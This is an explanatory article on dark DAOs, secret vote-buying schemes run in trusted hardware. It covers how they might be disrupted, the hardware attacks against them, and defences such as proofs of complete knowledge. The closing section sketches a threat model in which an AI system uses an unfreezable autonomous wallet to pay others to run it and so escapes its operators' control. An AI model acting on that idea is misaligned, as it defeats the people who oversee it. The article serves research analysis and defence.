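Fábrega and colleagues warn that the scores are better for following one DAO over time than for comparing several. They also sorted each DAO's voters into three groups, so the largest group always had at least a third of the tokens, and even a very fragmented DAO would have looked fairly concentrated. Judging by the Nakamoto coefficients, which don't have this problem, a briber could win over a majority in any of these DAOs by dealing with fewer than 30 holders.

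A later Cornell study, which Juels also worked on, examined 3,844 votes in 31 DAOs and found that voting power was extremely concentrated, as reported in DL News' *DAO whales an obstacle to voting privacy, Cornell researchers say*. Even if the ballots were secret, the researchers could work out at least one voter's choice 81% of the time, because the published totals revealed how large holders voted. A briber can therefore often check, without trusted hardware, that large holders voted as agreed.

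The argument from concentration has a weakness, however, because voting-bloc entropy counts everyone who does not vote as one bloc, called the "inactivity whale". A DAO can therefore look concentrated merely because most of its members are apathetic. These members may be thousands of small holders who have never met, so a briber cannot make a single deal with them as a bloc. But they are the people a dark DAO is best at recruiting, and the 2023 paper says it would be rational for all of them to accept a bribe. With turnout at about 20% or less in all five DAOs, their votes could outweigh those of everyone who takes part.

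Whales might also find a dark DAO useful, because it is the only option that keeps a deal secret without requiring the parties to trust each other. A private agreement depends on trust, and an open smart contract is visible to everyone. Juels and his co-authors are probably right that bribers can manage without a dark DAO in today's DAOs, but bribers may still have a reason to use one.

Neither the 2023 paper nor its 2025 successor reports that a dark DAO has bought votes in a real organization, and both treat large-scale bribery as a future risk. The known vote purchases in Arbitrum went through LobbyFi, which operates openly. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no dark DAO has been used, since a successful one would leave few traces. But a large one would have to advertise to thousands of small holders, some of whom would probably talk. A small one serving a few large holders who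 already know each other could more easily have escaped notice.

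## Can a dark DAO be kept out or shut down?

In the 2018 Hacking Distributed post, Daian and colleagues claimed that nobody participating in the target blockchain can "detect, censor, or stop the attack", because the organization exists off-chain. This claim covers only the blockchain's operators and users, but a dark DAO also depends on people elsewhere, including the maker of the chip, whoever runs the machines, the bribers and the vote sellers. The claim also groups together different kinds of control. Someone who can see what the code does may be unable to block its actions, and being able to block them doesn't necessarily mean being able to change the code or end it.

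The claim that a dark DAO cannot be kept out or shut down largely holds if only the target blockchain's operators try to stop it. Ethereum's operators cannot tell a bought vote from an honest one, so they could block bought votes only by blocking honest ones too. They cannot shut the dark DAO down either, because it runs on machines they do not control.

Austgen and colleagues knew of no way for an outsider to disrupt their 2023 prototype, such as flooding it with requests, apart from buying votes. They suggest that a later version could submit the votes itself from inside trusted hardware, so that even a paying briber would not learn the sellers' addresses. An investigator might still match activity on the dark DAO's blockchain with votes that appear elsewhere soon afterwards, though random delays would make this harder.

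The members of the target DAO still have one strong power, deciding which keys may vote, and the main defence against dark DAOs relies on it.

### Who else could stop it?

In 2018, Intel was the obvious company to block a dark DAO, because one running on Intel's SGX would have needed a licence from it. Daian and colleagues thought Intel was unlikely to license malicious software, but they expected this obstacle to fade as other chips came to offer remote attestation, which some Android phones already did. The 2023 prototype avoids the obstacle by running as a smart contract on Oasis Sapphire, whose operators already run trusted hardware, so nobody has to ask Intel to approve it.

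The move to Sapphire gave that network's operators some power instead. If enough of them agreed, they could refuse transactions addressed to a known dark DAO, because every transaction's recipient is public. The organizers could then put up a new copy for a few cents, which the operators would also have to find. Austgen and colleagues assume that Sapphire stays up and runs every contract correctly, so their security analysis doesn't cover operators refusing transactions.

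In the original design, the seller could switch off her own machine. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complete Knowledge* that a key locked in one machine guarantees only that either the briber's vote goes in or no vote does. This is still useful to the briber because it at least keeps an opponent from voting. A network of machines removes most of the uncertainty about whether the briber's vote goes in.

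A dark DAO also stops buying votes when its money runs out. The organizers can make their money last longer by running a campaign instead of buying votes one election at a time. Austgen and colleagues describe rewards for recruiting more sellers and bribes that pay out only if the campaign succeeds, for instance by getting a particular person onto a committee that hands out funds. Voters can refuse these offers, but a seller who has committed her vote cannot take it back.

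### When the hardware fails

So far, this assumes that secrets can't be extracted from trusted hardware. Daian and colleagues listed flaws in SGX as a weakness of their plan, but expected the cost of exploiting them to rise substantially. Researchers then broke SGX several times, including with Foreshadow in 2018, SGAxe in 2020 and ÆPIC Leak in 2022, and Intel patched these flaws. In October 2025, two more attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical access to a server could recover keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

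An attacker who can read protected memory can find out who has sold votes and how close the scheme is to acting. She can also copy the sellers' private keys and take their coins. An attacker with the attestation keys can pretend to run a program that she is not running. A seller could then collect a bribe through a fake wallet and still vote as she liked, and a briber could fake the promise to pay. Once people knew this was possible, sellers and bribers would have little reason to trust each other.

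Physical attacks are especially damaging to the 2018 design, because the seller has the machine at home. On Sapphire, the machines' operators have physical access instead, and the seller has to trust that none of them can extract her key.

However, breaking the trusted hardware does not necessarily save the DAO under attack, because whoever breaks it may have no interest in exposing the bribery. Encumbrance can also work without trusted hardware, through multiparty computation. Several parties each hold a share of the key and sign together, so none of them ever has the whole key.

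### Complete knowledge

The main defence requires each voter to prove that she could escape any such arrangement. Kelkar and colleagues, including Juels, Daian and Buterin, call this a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that some person has had unrestricted access to the private key.

An ordinary proof of knowledge, in which a person answers challenges that nobody could answer without the key, is not enough to keep out a dark DAO. Suppose Alice's key sits in a program that will vote only for Bob. Alice and the program can answer every challenge together, even though Alice cannot use the key to vote against Bob. A proof of complete knowledge also requires the key to pass, unencrypted, through a device on which the voter can eavesdrop. Alice could then copy her key and vote without the program, so the briber can no longer rely on it.

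Kelkar and colleagues built this in two main ways. The first uses trusted hardware, which dark DAOs can also use. The voter enters her key into a protected program, which certifies that it received the key in the open. This would fail if someone could run one protected program inside another, which the researchers assume is impractical.

The second uses a chip made for mining Bitcoin. Such a chip does one kind of calculation over a million times faster than an ordinary processor, and it accepts only unencrypted input. The method builds on a standard proof of knowledge called the Schnorr protocol. The voter chooses a random number k and commits to it without revealing it. She then receives a challenge c and answers with

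s = k + c × w,

where w is her private key. One answer gives nothing away, because k is unknown. But two answers with the same k reveal the key. If w is 7 and k is 10, the challenge 2 produces the answer 24 and the challenge 5 produces 45. Anyone who sees both can work out that w = (45 − 24) / (5 − 2) = 7. Real keys are enormous numbers and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, but the principle is the same.

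To pass, the voter has to find an answer that also solves a mining puzzle before a deadline. In the working version, each answer has about a 1.6% chance of leading to a solution, so she usually has to send the chip many answers with the same k. The verifier sees only the successful one and learns nothing about the key, but someone listening to the connection between her computer and the chip would see several answers and could calculate the key. A wallet designed to hide the key from her would have to do the mining inside trusted hardware, which is too slow.

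The test has 12 rounds of 12 seconds each, and the voter must succeed in at least seven to pass. An outdated mining machine that cost the researchers about $100 passes more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 ordinary processors would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts.

That margin depends heavily on how many processors the attacker has. By the same formulas, an attacker with 100,000 of them would pass about 85% of the time. A key needs to pass only once, because the proof stays valid indefinitely. A newer mining chip allows harder puzzles and a wider margin, but honest voters would then need access to a more expensive machine.

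### What it costs honest voters

Checking the mining proof on Ethereum used about 7.6 million units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation, and cost about $118 at October 2023 prices. Joining the prototype dark DAO that month would have cost Alice a third of a cent. She would pay for the proof only once per key, but many small holders would probably stop voting rather than pay $118, and turnout is already low. Borrowing someone else's mining machine would save her the $100 but require her to trust its owner with her key.

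Kelkar and colleagues also made a version for Android phones. The voter types her private key into an app, and the phone's trusted hardware certifies that she is running the genuine app on an unaltered system. Checking each certificate costs about 1.5 million gas, or $23 at the same prices. This version is less secure. One ASUS phone reportedly passed the integrity check even though its protections were broken, and a phone maker could link a voter's address to her device. Malicious apps might also trick people into typing in their keys. Kelkar and colleagues therefore recommend the phone version only as an extra layer of protection, or where a failure would do little harm.

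Any version proves only that the voter could have learned her key, not that she did. If a briber could detect whether she had looked, the briber could pay her not to. An attacker who breaks the trusted hardware can forge the proofs that depend on it, so hardware flaws that weaken a dark DAO also weaken this defence.

Complete knowledge doesn't help much when votes are public, because a briber can still check them and pay after the poll closes. To prevent this, a DAO also needs a voting system that keeps votes secret.

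### Why MACI and similar systems fail

One such system is minimal anti-collusion infrastructure, or MACI, which Buterin proposed in 2019. A voter registers a key and can later replace it in secret. If she gives the key to a briber, the briber cannot tell whether it still counts. But if a program has held the key from the start, it can refuse to sign the message that would replace the key, so the briber knows the key is still valid. Buterin acknowledged this weakness in the original proposal.

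Coercion-resistant systems from academic research have the same problem. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen and colleagues write that dark DAOs "effectively break" both MACI and Civitas, a coercion-resistant system published in 2008.

How much protection a proof of complete knowledge can restore depends on how the voter is supposed to deceive the briber. If she is supposed to vote again in secret, the proof restores the protection, because she has her key and can always use it again. The proof can also restore protection in MACI.

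In other systems, an authority sends each voter her key over a channel that nobody can tap, and she shows the briber a convincing fake. Complete knowledge helps less here. It stops the briber from gaining exclusive control of the real key, but a program in trusted hardware can still reveal to the briber which key is real. Kelkar and colleagues leave this problem open. They suggest that the voter could do everything inside one trusted program, but that program would have to be written for each voting system, and people would have to trust much more code.

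### Cheaper proofs

Two groups have since tried to do without mining chips. In *Human-Extractable ZK Proofs of Knowledge* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a direct response to dark DAOs, the voter has to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The proof ties the puzzles to her key so that any person who sees the puzzles and the queries behind them can extract the key. A wallet that hid the key would need a person to solve the puzzles, and that person could then take the key and the coins it controls. Yin and colleagues conclude that this would deter people from selling their votes.

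The scheme needs no special hardware, but it works only if programs cannot solve the puzzles. That is probably its weakest assumption, because AI models have become very good at reading images. If the wallet could run such a model inside trusted hardware, it could solve the puzzles without a person seeing them, and the key would stay hidden.

*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) keeps the puzzles of Kelkar and colleagues but makes the voter do the calculations one after another. An attacker then gains little by adding processors, and the puzzles need far fewer calculations, so an honest voter might manage with an ordinary computer. Kelkar and colleagues had considered this approach but found it tricky, because a program might do the revealing first steps inside trusted hardware and leave the rest to a faster machine outside.

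The sequential method works best against people who hold a key in shares, because exchanging messages slows them down at every step. A program in trusted hardware does not have this delay, so D'Antona and colleagues propose a variant that also needs a large amount of memory throughout. That variant matters more for dark DAOs because the existing prototypes use trusted hardware.

### Wallets without an owner

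Proofs of this kind can keep encumbered keys out of a vote, but they do not shut down the program that holds the keys. In the hardest case, which Austgen and colleagues call an autonomous wallet, only a smart contract manages the key. Unlike Alice's wallet in the earlier prototype, an autonomous wallet has no owner to give it instructions. The contract's rules determine what the wallet signs, and the wallet's creator has no special access unless those rules grant it. The creator does not have the key, so could not hand it over even if a court ordered it.

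The wallet still depends on the blockchain that runs the contract. If Sapphire stopped working, nobody could sign with the key, and the wallet's coins on Ethereum would be stuck even if Ethereum was running normally. *Liquefaction* therefore includes a fallback in case the host blockchain fails. This protects users' assets, and it also means that closing one network might not end the wallet. But any fallback needs a route to the key outside the original network, which gives an attacker another target. The main security analysis assumes idealized hardware, so it doesn't cover attacks like those of 2025.

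### Could an AI system use one?

"Autonomous" here means only that the wallet runs without an operator, following fixed rules rather than choosing goals or making plans. The 2018 post does not mention AI. Juels made the connection to AI in 2024, in interviews about *The Oracle*, a thriller in which the US government enlists a blockchain researcher to stop a weaponized crypto protocol. He told CoinDesk that people increasingly recognized that the financial system could be "a vector of AI escape", and added, "If you control money, you can have an impact on the real world." That November, a podcast interview with Juels, Epicenter's *Chainlink* episode, covered criminal smart contracts, AI and dark DAOs.

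The dangerous contract in the novel is fixed code. According to net.wars' review of *The Oracle*, the contract offers a bounty for an assassination and stores words likely to appear in an announcement of the victim's death. When someone claims the bounty, it searches news sources for those words and pays if it finds them. Juels had studied criminal smart contracts in a 2016 paper with Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, but he says contracts like the novel's are not feasible with today's technology and may never be.

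People who cannot stop a fixed program can still study its rules and adapt, for example by requiring proofs of complete knowledge. An AI system that chose its own actions would be harder to contain this way, because it could respond by changing its offers or moving to another network. It would be easier to stop, however, because it needs computers to run on, and whoever operates them can switch them off. An autonomous wallet could weaken that control, since an AI system with funds that its operators could not freeze might pay someone else to run it. The dark DAO prototypes do none of this. People wrote the programs and decide which votes to buy and how much to pay.
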